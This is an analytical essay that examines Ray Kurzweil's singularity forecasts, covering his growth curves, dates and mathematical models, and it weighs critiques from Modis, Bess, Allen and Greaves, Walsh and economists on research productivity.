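# Ray Kurzweil's Singularity and the Case for a More Realistic Forecast of Technology

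## What Kurzweil predicts and how he argues for it

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author who forecasts technology by extending long-term growth curves. He predicts that artificial intelligence (AI) will match human intelligence by 2029 and that people will merge with their machines by 2045, which he calls the singularity. He expects both to make human life far better. His critics doubt his growth curves, the speed at which he expects inventions to reach ordinary life, and his optimism about the results. Many also object to his starting point, and would begin a forecast with the technology people already use, much of it old, and its effects on them. The economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's best-known book in 2005. When he reprinted the review in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), he added that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away.

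### Where the idea comes from

Kurzweil studied computer science and literature at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then went into business with his own products, including a machine that recognised print in any typeface and read it aloud, and later music synthesizers. He has since worked on language technology at Google. He is now chief AI officer of a robotics firm he co-founded, according to *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, an MIT News report on a lecture he gave in October 2025.

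Kurzweil's forecasting grew out of his work as an inventor. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalls that he came to think in the 1970s that most inventions fail because of bad timing, even when the laboratory can make them work. An inventor has to design for the components and markets that will exist when the product is ready, so Kurzweil began to model how fast processors, memory and communications were improving. He then came to pursue the modeling for its own sake.

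The idea that history speeds up long predates Kurzweil. The American historian Henry Adams titled a chapter of *The Education of Henry Adams*, which he printed privately in 1907, "A Law of Acceleration". He used coal as his measure, and roughly estimated that world output had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of technology as approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Quiggin traces the word "singularity" to von Neumann's conversations with another mathematician, Stanislaw Ulam.

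Adams and von Neumann were talking about the pace of change in general, but in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good made a narrower argument about machines. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge applied von Neumann's word, "singularity", to Good's idea in a 1983 magazine article, a 1986 novel and a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium.

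Kurzweil's contribution was to make the second idea part of the first. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and its sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he argues that machines that improve machines are the latest stage of an acceleration that began with the first living cells. He predicts dates for the singularity, which he defines as a future period in which technical change is so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life.

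### The dates

The first date rests on a short chain of expectations in the 2005 book. Supercomputers would have enough raw power to emulate a human brain by about 2010, and personal computers by about 2020. Good software models of human intelligence would follow by the mid-2020s. With hardware and software both in hand, computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. (In that test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell the machine from a person.)

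In the 2025 lecture, Kurzweil forecast that people will begin merging with AI in the 2030s, when robots the size of molecules will enter the brain through its capillaries, without surgery, and connect it to the cloud, the remote data centres that already do much of a phone's work. Around 2032, he expects medicine to start adding more than a year of life expectancy per year. He dates the singularity to 2045, and said that by then people will have fully merged with AI and their intelligence will have grown a millionfold.

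Kurzweil has not moved his main dates. *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian press report from Mediafax, says he gave 2045 in the 2005 book and kept it, together with 2029, in the 2024 sequel. In 2024 he told the American radio programme Science Friday that machines would probably pass the Turing test before 2029, but that he saw no reason to change that forecast and was sticking with 2045. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for human-level AI, from the Moonshots podcast: "In 1999, I predicted 2029 for AGI and I still predict 2029." He most recently stated both dates in a January 2026 podcast, which Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown* summarises. Fortune once gave 2027 as his year for computers overtaking people, but that matches nothing he has published under his own name.

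Kurzweil has kept his dates but changed what he predicts for each. In 2005, his test for the end of the 2020s was the Turing test. According to Lifeboat's summary, he set that test aside in January 2026 because passing it only requires matching an ordinary person, and he now takes human-level AI to mean expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine them. This standard is much harder to meet by the same deadline, so his forecast has become bolder. Anyone who scores it in 2029 will first have to choose which version to use.

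The 2045 date similarly depends on the choice of threshold. Kurzweil points out that growth rates stay mathematically finite throughout the singularity, and that the change only looks like a rupture to people living through it. A smooth curve has no special point that would fix the date, and his thresholds vary. In the 2025 lecture, intelligence grows a millionfold by 2045, while in Lifeboat's summary it grows a thousandfold. A millionfold increase takes about twenty doublings and a thousandfold increase about ten, so at one doubling a year, roughly the pace he has long claimed for computing, the two thresholds are a decade apart.

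### Curves of computing power

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal period of time, while linear growth adds the same amount. Kurzweil often explains it with the story of the inventor of chess, who asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, and double the previous number on each square after that. Halfway through, the inventor has about four billion grains, roughly what one large field produces. By the last square the total is about 18 million trillion, and the emperor is bankrupt. A series like this looks almost flat at first on ordinary graph paper, then rises steeply. It forms a straight line on logarithmic paper, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies by ten, and the slope of the line shows the growth rate.

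The evidence Kurzweil cares most about is a chart of price-performance, the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum in constant money buys. In *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With A.I.*, a 2024 New York Times article, he held up a sheet showing how much computing a dollar had bought over 85 years and said the rising line was why the singularity was just 20 years off. An early version of the chart is in Kurzweil (2001), *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the essay that sets out his theory at length. It plots 49 calculators and computers, from the electromechanical machines of the 1890 United States census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. The line climbs through all five kinds of hardware. Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only integrated circuits.

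In 2001 the line did more than climb. Even on logarithmic paper it curved upwards: price-performance had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth, growth whose rate is itself growing exponentially. He fitted a formula to it:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

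The formula implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, a little over one year in 2000 and eight months by the late 2040s. To turn it into dates, he estimates that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. By the formula, a thousand dollars buys that much computing power around 2023 and the equivalent of ten billion brains, his round number for the human race, around 2049. He concedes that his figure for the brain might be wrong by orders of magnitude, but argues that growth is so fast that such an error would shift the date by only a few years.

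The curvature matters more than Kurzweil suggests, and he has since stopped claiming it, or at least stopped mentioning it. In 2024 he described to Science Friday "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", with the same step every year for 81 years. A straight line means a constant doubling time, which is ordinary exponential growth and a weaker claim than the one he made in 2001. If the growth rate in his formula stays at its level for 2000, a thousand dollars buys one brain's worth of calculation around 2028 instead of 2023, but the whole human race's worth only around 2068, almost two decades later than under the original formula. Assuming a constant growth rate therefore weakens his forecast for 2029 much less than his forecasts for the middle of the century.

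### Why the growth should continue

No single technology grows exponentially for long, and Kurzweil does not claim otherwise. Each follows an S-curve, in which progress is slow while people learn how to make the technology work, then fast, and then levels off as the method nears its physical limit. Vacuum tubes, for example, shrank until nobody could make them smaller and keep the vacuum. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, because transistor features would by then be only a few atoms wide. He named three-dimensional circuits as the likely sixth kind of hardware.

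Kurzweil's claim is about a sequence of technologies. Suppose each kind of hardware improves a thousandfold in ten years and then stalls, and a successor takes over at the level where it stopped. Each technology follows an S-curve, but the combined curve still grows a thousandfold every decade, or about one doubling a year. This growth continues only if each successor arrives on time and has as much room for improvement as the last. Critics of the curves question whether these two conditions will hold.

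Kurzweil thinks successors will keep coming because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *Kurzweil's Law*, Kurzweil (2004) argues that an evolutionary process uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially. For example, the first computer designers drew their circuits in pen on paper, while later designers had design software running on earlier computers and could work out a very complex system in a couple of days. He sees the same feedback in biology, where later stages of evolution went faster after DNA provided a way to record the results of earlier ones. Also, as computing gets cheaper, more people buy it, and the revenue pays for more research. The industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to sales of more than a trillion dollars a year by 2005.

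The 2001 essay turns this into a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. With constants a and b:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, therefore dW/dt = abW

The solution is ordinary exponential growth. He then lets spending on computation, N, grow exponentially too, at a rate n, and makes the yearly addition to knowledge proportional to N times V. Now the growth rate of W is itself growing exponentially:

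W = W₀ × exp[(ab/n)(e^(nt) − 1)], taking N = e^(nt)

That is the double exponential he wants. (The solution he prints in the essay is a different one. It simplifies to an exponent in t², which rises more slowly, so his equations serve him better than his algebra does.)

Nearly everything in Kurzweil's argument depends on the assumption that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount to knowledge, however much people already know. He defends his assumption about how knowledge increases computing power as conservative, because separate improvements to a computer multiply each other's effects. He says much less to defend his assumption about how computing power increases knowledge. If knowledge in the simple model grew at a rate proportional to the square root of computing power (V), it would increase only as the square of time, and growth would not be exponential unless spending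 made it so.

Kurzweil addresses the most common objection, which is that exponential growth always exhausts some resource. Rabbits newly arrived in Australia, for example, multiply until they run short of food. He replies that technology draws on two resources that do not run short in the same way. The first is its own accumulated order, which gives each generation better tools. The second is the variety of its surroundings, meaning human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit to computation, but he does not expect computation to reach it this century.

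### From computers to everything else

Kurzweil extends the law from computing to human bodies and household goods by arguing that other fields are turning into information technologies. Biology is his main case. Once researchers could read genes as data, the speed of their progress depended on sequencing machines and computers, and the cost and speed of sequencing follow their own curves. He makes much the same argument about brain scanning, whose resolution he said in 2005 was doubling every year. He thought enough scanning would let engineers copy the brain's methods, which would provide the software for human-level AI.

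Physical goods come last. In an essay reissued in *Celebrating: 15 Year Anniversary of the Book The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2020) observes that the raw materials in a clock, a camera and a tape recorder are worth a few pennies, and that the rest of their value is the knowledge that went into design and manufacture. He expects knowledge to make up practically 100 per cent of the value of such goods by 2030. Once nanotechnology can assemble objects from cheap materials at the molecular scale, he argues, making a camera will be a matter of downloading the right file.

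This step is weaker than the one before. Kurzweil has measurements over time for sequencing, as he does for computer memory, but only an illustration for the knowledge in a camera. The illustration is good, but a camera whose value is mostly design still has to be made in a factory, and we can't tell from the illustration how fast the factory will change.

Economists distinguish invention, the making of a new technique, from innovation, the turning of that technique into a usable product, and both from diffusion, the spread of the product through society. In Kurzweil's early work, for example, a method that let a computer recognise letters in any typeface was an invention, and a machine that used the method to read books aloud was an innovation. Diffusion happens when libraries, offices and blind readers get such machines and change their habits around them, and it depends on prices, training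 and institutions as much as on the method. It can take years to turn a technique into a product, and decades for a good product to reach most of its users.

The price-performance chart tracks machines that people had already built, so it belongs to the first two stages. Kurzweil's most famous forecasts, of brains linked to the cloud and lives without a fixed end, are about the third. He knows that he has to connect the two, and he offers some evidence from the internet. Within about ten years of its beginnings, a quarter of the population of advanced countries was using the World Wide Web. By his account, internet adoption also followed a smooth exponential through the stock-market boom and bust around 2000, and only share prices departed from the trend. This is fair evidence about the internet, but it is less useful for predicting the adoption of a device that has to pass through the capillaries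 of the brain, because regulators and surgeons will influence whether people can use it.

### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil argues that most forecasters miss exponential growth because they extrapolate in a straight line. Any short piece of an exponential curve looks straight, and people give most weight to the last few years, so even experts project the present pace forward. He calls this the "intuitive linear" view and contrasts it with the "historical exponential" view. The linear view leads people to expect too little over long periods, but he thinks they expect too much over short ones because they leave out necessary details. He counts the dot-com investors among those who noticed the exponential growth but ignored its actual rate.

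The example everybody repeats is his claim that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The arithmetic is simple. Assume that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. Give each decade the rate it reaches at its end, so that the first counts double, the second fourfold and the tenth 1,024-fold:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 10 × 2,046 = 20,460

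This overcounts, because the rate is below its final value for most of each decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is the area under the curve, which is (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1).

| How one counts each decade | Years of progress in a century |
|---|---|
| At the rate it starts with | 10,230 |
| With the rate rising smoothly | about 14,800 |
| At the rate it ends with | 20,460 |

The 2001 essay explicitly states the assumption that the "paradigm shift rate" is doubling approximately every decade. The essay also gives a smaller figure, a century of progress in only 25 calendar years, which comes from the same generous counting. Ten years at double the starting rate, ten at four times and five at eight times make exactly 100. If the rate rises smoothly, 25 years yield 67 years of progress, and the full hundred takes just under 30. Kurzweil adds that the acceleration is itself accelerating,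 which neither figure includes, so by his own account both are too low.

Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress depends much more on the doubling time than on the counting method. If the rate of progress doubled every 15 years, a century would contain about 2,200 years of progress on the smooth count. If it doubled every 20 years, the total would be about 900. Kurzweil reports the doubling time as a result of his models.

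He also uses the calculation in arguments. During a debate on nanotechnology, a Nobel laureate dismissed the worry about self-replicating machines, saying nobody would see any for a hundred years. Kurzweil agreed that the work would take a hundred years at today's pace, but said that acceleration would reduce this to 25 calendar years. This conversion is fair if the laureate's estimate assumed today's pace, but it counts the acceleration twice if he had already allowed for better tools.

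Kurzweil defines a paradigm shift as a fundamental change in the way people approach a problem, so the rate of progress should be the number of such changes in a given time. His evidence in the 2005 book is a chart that plots each milestone by its date and the wait for the next one. For example, two billion years passed between the origin of life and complex cells, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web. He combined fifteen such lists from different sources and still got a roughly straight line. But both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line means that the waits shrink in proportion to the distance from the present. If the rate doubled every ten years, the line would have a different shape. The ten-year figure is his estimate of the current pace and doesn't come from the chart.

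Kurzweil's sum works only if a year of progress stays the same size from one decade to the next, and it is hard to find a measure that meets this condition. Computing power per dollar does not, because by his account it doubles every year, which over a century multiplies it by a number with 31 digits. Income per head does not either, since 20,000 years of growth at 2 per cent a year would multiply it by a number with more than 170 digits. Quantities that grow by a fixed amount each year fit better. In the essays reissued in 2020, Kurzweil puts the rise in life expectancy at more than a hundred days a year, and 20,000 years at that pace would add about 5,500 years to a life, but life expectancy does not measure technology as a whole. Counting paradigm shifts brings back the problem of size, since somebody has to decide whether the Web counts for as much as the wheel.

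Without a unit for measuring progress, Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years only restates his assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade. His claim that the twenty-first century will see about a thousand times the progress of the twentieth comes from the same assumption, since doubling ten times gives 1,024. The price-performance curve uses a real unit, calculations per second per dollar, so anyone can check it.

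### Why the present looks flat

Kurzweil can use exponential growth to answer people who want to start from technology as it is. He says exponential trends were already under way a thousand years ago, but were at such an early stage that they looked like no trend at all. People correctly expected their grandchildren to live as their own grandparents had. On this view, people who see modest change today are making the same observation at a later point on the same curve.

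Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with a parable about a lake owner who watches for lily pads, which double in number every few days. For months he sees only small patches. With less than 1 per cent of the water covered, he takes his family on holiday, and he returns a few weeks later to find the whole lake covered and the fish dead. Seven doublings, which multiply the lily pads by 128, were enough to cover it. The internet grew in the same way. The general public did not notice when it went from 20,000 nodes to 80,000 in two years in the 1980s, but everybody noticed a decade later when it went from 20 million to 80 million in the same length of time.

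Kurzweil's favourite real example is the Human Genome Project. He recalls that in 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome and doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen years. He told Fortune that seven years into the project, when it had done 1 per cent, critics called it impossible, although 1 per cent was only seven doublings from the end. The two figures are consistent. If the project had transcribed a ten-thousandth of the genome in the first year and doubled its output annually, it would have completed about 1.3 per cent after seven years and finished during the fourteenth.

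The reply answers people who think that slow change today rules out fast change later. It does not show that fast change is coming, since progress also looks flat in a technology that is going nowhere. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the world was reaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable, but an exponential curve has no knee. The apparent bend depends on the scale of the graph and moves to the right when the vertical axis covers a larger range. At every point on an exponential curve, the past looks flat and the future looks steep, so people cannot tell from how the present looks whether they are on one.

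Measurements over time can reveal exponential growth, and in Kurzweil's best examples they were available. Engineers had counted internet nodes and genome laboratories knew how many bases they had read, just as the lake owner in his example could have counted the lily pads. Someone who starts with present-day technology and keeps such counts is doing what Kurzweil recommends. For AI, he can point to the price of computing. For the robots that he predicts will link brains to the cloud in the 2030s, the closest measure in his 2001 essay is the general shrinking of machines, by a factor of about 5.6 in each dimension per decade. That trend helps predict how small a device can get, but not whether it can do anything useful inside a capillary.

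## Critics who say the curves will bend

Some of Kurzweil's most persistent critics forecast the way he does, by fitting curves to measurements collected over long periods and extending the curves, but they disagree with him about the shape. The best known is Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster who had collected many of the dates in Kurzweil's chart of milestones. Modis saw the same crowding of events but concluded that change is about to slow down.

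### Modis and the S-curve

Kurzweil accepts that each single technology follows an S-curve. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that everything that grows naturally does so, including whole sequences of technologies. The simplest S-curve is the logistic, in which the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. With a ceiling M, a midpoint t₀ and a steepness α, the formula is:

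X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Long before the midpoint, the second term in the S-curve's denominator is so large that the 1 beside it is negligible, and the formula reduces to ordinary exponential growth. When the S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by p/(1 − p) of the S-curve's value. The gap is about 1 per cent when the S-curve is at 1 per cent of its ceiling, and 15 per cent when it is at 13 per cent. Modis thinks most people would agree that the two curves are impossible to confuse by then.

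He uses this to estimate how much growth is left. He defines Kurzweil's "knee" as the moment when growth starts to have serious effects on society. In his examples of American oil, transistors and world population, the knee came at between 7 and 13 per cent of the ceiling. That leaves at most a fourteenfold increase, or fewer than four doublings. Kurzweil's forecast requires many more. In his 2001 essay, there are 33 doublings between the year when a thousand dollars buys one brain's worth of computing and the year when it buys ten billion brains' worth.

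Kurzweil replies that the curves will bend, but too late to matter. His 2005 book addresses this in the chapter answering his critics, under the heading "A Virtually Unlimited Limit". He and Modis therefore agree about the general shape of the curves but disagree about M, the ceiling. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also reads Kurzweil as expecting a late bend, but he doubts that the trends will last that long.

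Modis has little evidence about where the ceiling of an S-curve lies. For transistors, he chose a ceiling that would end growth by the late 2020s instead of estimating it from the data. His rule that nothing below a tenth of its final size can matter much to society comes partly from tree seedlings, which rabbits can eat. The rule is sensible for trees because foresters know how tall trees get, but nobody knows the final size of computing. A technology at a thousandth of its ceiling could already have changed the world.

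### Why early data cannot settle it

Modis found that an exponential fits cumulative American oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve does. The two curves diverge only when production has reached about a fifth of its ceiling. A forecaster in 1950 could not have found that ceiling from ninety years of good production data and would have needed an estimate of the oil in the ground.

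Modis fitted S-curves to world population twice. One, based on data from 1900 to 2009, flattens out during this century. The other, based on data from the time of Christ to 2000, has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, reached around the year 2700. Its data points are fifty years apart, which hides the recent slowdown. He reports that a ceiling estimated from so early a part of the curve can be wrong by up to 75 per cent either way, at 90 per cent confidence, but that margin is too small to reconcile the two ceilings. Modis doesn't find the larger number absurd, since one S-curve can follow another, but by the same reasoning computing could have more S-curves to come.

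The bend also arrives with little warning in a fast-growing technology. Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every year until it nears a ceiling. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the two curves are practically the same. Computing power reaches 13 per cent in under four years and 90 per cent about six years after that. At 13 per cent, the gap between the curves is about 15 per cent, which would be too small to see on Kurzweil's logarithmic chart. His straight line of more than eighty years is therefore good evidence that growth has been exponential, but almost no evidence of how far away the ceiling is. Even a ceiling a thousand times higher would postpone the bend by only ten years, so growth can stay exponential until the middle of the century only if the ceiling is enormously far above current levels.

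A slowdown is easier to detect once it has begun. Kurzweil treated American output as an exponential, and Modis found that an S-curve fits it about three times better on a standard measure of error. Part of that advantage is automatic, because the S-curve, a logistic, has an extra adjustable number and includes the exponential as a limiting case. The fit is still much better, which suggests that American growth has been slowing. This doesn't show that output has a ceiling, since growth can slow without output ever leveling off.

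Physics might set a ceiling on growth that the data cannot establish. Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, starts from an estimate that the internet uses 2 per cent of the world's electricity and calculates that it would need all of it by about 2063. His arithmetic doesn't hold together. Going from 2 per cent to 100 takes fewer than six doublings, which would take about a decade at the doubling times he gives of one or two years, and this assumes that the energy needed to store a byte never falls. Energy does limit computing, but engineers keep raising the limit. The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, notes that the number of computations per joule has doubled about every 19 months since the 1950s.

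### Do sequences of S-curves level off too?

Kurzweil expects a new technology to take over whenever an old one stalls, but Modis replies that such sequences also have limits. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases, each wave followed a small S-curve, and together the waves formed a large one. In Modis's model, the small curves get longer and larger until the middle of the large curve, then shorter and smaller. He therefore treats shortening product lives as a sign of exhaustion. For example, if the names of computer products change three times as often as they used to, one could infer that the technology is about 87 per cent used up.

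Kurzweil infers acceleration from the shortening intervals between paradigms. The intervals also shorten in Modis's model, but the gains shrink with them, so the size of the gains can distinguish the two views. If Kurzweil's chart of computing per dollar is accurate, the gains have not shrunk, and his view fits computing better than Modis's does.

Kurzweil's exponential curves may not fit many other technologies. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* argues that he cherry-picked his examples and left out the many technologies that have not accelerated. When the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether he was choosing points to fit his curves, Kurzweil answered that the trends become clearer as he adds more points. That is a fair answer about which computers he plotted, but it does not explain why he charted some technologies and left out others.

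### A century of progress in eight hours

The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, tries to show that Kurzweil's reasoning ends in absurdity. He starts from Kurzweil's claim that the twentieth century's progress would have taken only twenty years at the pace of the year 2000. The same amount of progress would next take fourteen years, and then seven. Bess keeps halving the time until, at the fifteenth step, about 27 years on, a twentieth century's worth of change takes roughly eight hours. He compares this with a nuclear chain reaction, which doubles very fast until it has consumed its fuel or blown it apart.

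Exponential growth does not imply this absurd conclusion. If the rate of progress doubles smoothly every ten years, the first t years produce (10/ln 2) × (2^(t/10) − 1) years' worth of progress at the starting rate. Setting this equal to 20, 40, 60 and so on gives the time each block takes.

| Block of twenty years' progress | Time it takes in Bess's sequence | Time it takes with a steady ten-year doubling |
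|---|---|---|
| 1st | 14 years | 12.5 years |
| 2nd | 7 years | 6.6 years |
| 3rd | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 4th | 1.75 years | 3.4 years |
| 15th | about 8 hours | about 11 months |

Kurzweil's intervals of fourteen and seven years are close to the first two steps of steady growth, so Bess understandably took them for the start of a halving sequence. The two patterns diverge from the third step. Intervals that keep halving never add up to more than 28 years, so Bess's sequence would fit unlimited progress into the years before 2028. Kurzweil cannot have meant the halving to go on forever, because he expects 20,000 years of progress in the whole century, which is only about a thousand blocks of 20 years.

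Bess in effect describes hyperbolic growth. In his sequence, the rate of progress t years after 2000 is about 29/(28 − t) times its starting rate, and it becomes infinite when t reaches 28. Walsh contrasts 1/(1 − t), which has a true mathematical singularity at t = 1, with the exponential 2^t, which stays finite at every date. Kurzweil predicts finite growth. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) told the writer Kevin Kelly that his metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, where densities are finite but large enough to make it hard to see past.

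Kurzweil has also claimed that the growth rate itself rises, which helps Bess a little. Steady doubling would reach the eight-hour century in about 2145. If the growth rate also rose 3.4-fold every hundred years, as it does in Kurzweil's 2001 formula for computing, the date would be about 2083, within the lifetime of people now living. Kurzweil would then have to say what a twentieth century's worth of change in eight hours would consist of. But progress would still be finite on every date, and nothing like the eight-hour century would happen in the 2020s.

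Bess's argument works much better against the milestone chart, because the waits between milestones shrink hyperbolically. Modis worked out the consequences with his own data, 302 events that he grouped into 28 milestones. He assumed that all milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the change it brings multiplied by the wait for the next one, so a shorter wait means more change. He then fitted an exponential curve and an S-curve to the change per milestone. On the exponential curve, the next milestones would come in 2009, 2015 and 2018. By 2022 there would be one every six days, and less than a year later an infinite amount of change. On the S-curve, the next two milestones would come in 2033 and 2078, and the rate of change had already peaked in the mid-1990s.

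In 2012, Modis saw no obvious candidate for the milestone due in 2009. That absence and Kurzweil's own insistence that growth is finite both count against extending the chart. But the S-curve depends on the same data, which Modis admits are weak. One list came without dates, so he added them, and another consisted of his own guesses. He also wonders whether the milestones crowd together only because people remember recent events better, in which case there was never any acceleration in the data to level off.

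According to Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the acceleration but rejects the idea of a break in history. Chaisson expects superintelligent machines, but sees no reason to rank them above earlier increases in complexity in the history of the universe.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in a 2011 article that a "complexity brake" slows scientific progress. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they wrote, they need ever more specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories have to become more complicated. By this argument, each new finding about the brain makes the next one harder to reach, so faster computers need not produce faster understanding.

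AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes Allen's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. The software could come from understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought the first was unlikely by 2045, because scientists had only begun to understand the brain and their progress would have to speed up massively. He and Greaves did not think duplicating brains would remove the need for that understanding. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird, whose flight nobody could simulate from a complete anatomical diagram without also knowing how the parts work together.

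Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. His main argument was that the brain repeats a limited number of patterns many times, so researchers need to learn only those patterns. He reasoned that the genome, which contains the brain's design, compresses to about 50 million bytes, far too little to specify every connection separately.

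The genome's small size is a good argument against the idea that every circuit in the brain has its own separate design. It is a weaker answer to the complexity brake, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. The genome also doesn't contain what a particular brain has learned. Fifty million bytes is an upper limit on the length of the inherited instructions, but Allen and Greaves were worried about explaining the finished brain.

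Others dispute Allen and Greaves's premise that people must understand cognition before they can reproduce it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argues that scanning lets people model systems they do not understand, but Allen and Greaves's bird example counts against this. Building AI from scratch has worked better than scanning. Walsh noted in 2016 that recent advances in speech recognition and computer vision had come largely from larger data sets and deeper neural networks, the layered programs that adjust themselves to examples. Engineers made these advances without a deep theory of cognition. According to *Existential risk from AI*, which quotes their article at length, Allen and Greaves held that nobody could write the software that would start a singularity without such a theory. That claim now looks too strong for AI itself. Their argument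 has more force against Kurzweil's forecast that people will connect their brains to the cloud, because an engineer has to know how a particular brain works to extend it.

### Diminishing returns and two series

Walsh expected in 2016 that machines would surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He doubts that they would then improve themselves at an exponential rate. AI researchers, he observes, often make easy gains at first and then struggle. A system might improve itself for ever and still not get very far. If each generation adds half as much as the one before, its total intelligence, starting from 1, is:

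1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 2

It never gets beyond double its starting point. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies with another series in which every gain is smaller than the last:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ...

This harmonic series grows without limit because its terms can be grouped into sums that each exceed a half: 1/3 + 1/4, then the next four terms, then the next eight, and so on. Diminishing returns therefore imply a ceiling only if they diminish fast enough, and Walsh's halving is just one example of a rate.

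Yampolskiy's series offers little support for the singularity, though. It passes 2 at the fourth term and 4 at the thirty-first, but it needs 12,367 terms to pass 10. A machine that improved like this would have no ceiling, but its progress would keep slowing, so there would be no explosion. Exponential growth requires each generation to improve on the last by a constant percentage, so that the gains get larger. Yampolskiy suggests that a better system might also make better discoveries about how to improve itself. That is possible, but it is the point in dispute, and he concedes elsewhere in the paper that the easy improvements are likely to come first.

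The two series also leave out the time between generations. Small gains can add up to rapid growth if generations arrive faster and faster, but even constant percentage gains can produce very slow growth if each generation takes longer than the last. So the argument needs evidence about how much research effort each improvement takes.

### More researchers for the same progress

The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) looked for that evidence in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They split the rate of progress into two factors:

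growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which allows for equipment and pay. It then compares this number with a measure of results in several fields. For computer chips, that measure is the density of transistors, which doubled about every two years throughout the period studied. But keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014, the end of the period, as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years.

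In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of AI forecasts, the political scientists Fisher and Severini report that the economists found sharp declines in research productivity in agriculture and cancer research as well as in chips, and that research productivity overall may be halving about every 13 years. Fisher and Severini contrast this with the doubling that believers in accelerating returns would expect. The contrast is a little unfair, because research productivity measures results per researcher, while Kurzweil's charts show total results. Transistor density still grew exponentially in those years because the industry kept hiring more researchers.

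The figures weaken the theory behind the charts more than the charts themselves. In the second version of Kurzweil's 2001 model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to N, the amount spent on computation. If the number of chip researchers is a fair stand-in for N, an eighteenfold rise should have made progress about eighteen times faster. Instead, the pace stayed roughly the same. This is evidence against a rising growth rate, and it is consistent with the straight line that Kurzweil has shown more recently.

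If research productivity in chips keeps halving every ten years, the number of researchers has to double every ten years to keep progress on its straight line. Another eighteenfold rise would take that number to more than 300 times its level in the early 1970s. The world will run out of suitable people long before such increases become routine, so sooner or later progress has to slow unless machines take over much of the research, as Kurzweil expects. Progress can slow this way without reaching a ceiling of the kind Modis looks for, because it slows when people can no longer supply the growing research effort needed to keep up the pace.

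### Bottlenecks against innovations

Fisher and Severini describe the dispute in terms of bottlenecks and innovations. A bottleneck is a field whose slow progress holds up others that depend on it. As technology gets more complex, bottlenecks tend to multiply and become harder to break, while each innovation helps people break more of them. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster than innovations and is steady if the two grow at the same pace. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next one easier, and the result is Kurzweil's singularity.

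The comparison explains why both sides can find evidence. Innovations arrived on time to keep transistor density rising, but getting past the bottlenecks took eighteen times as many researchers. Nobody has a common unit for the two quantities, just as Kurzweil has none for progress, so the comparison can help organise a forecast but can't produce a date.

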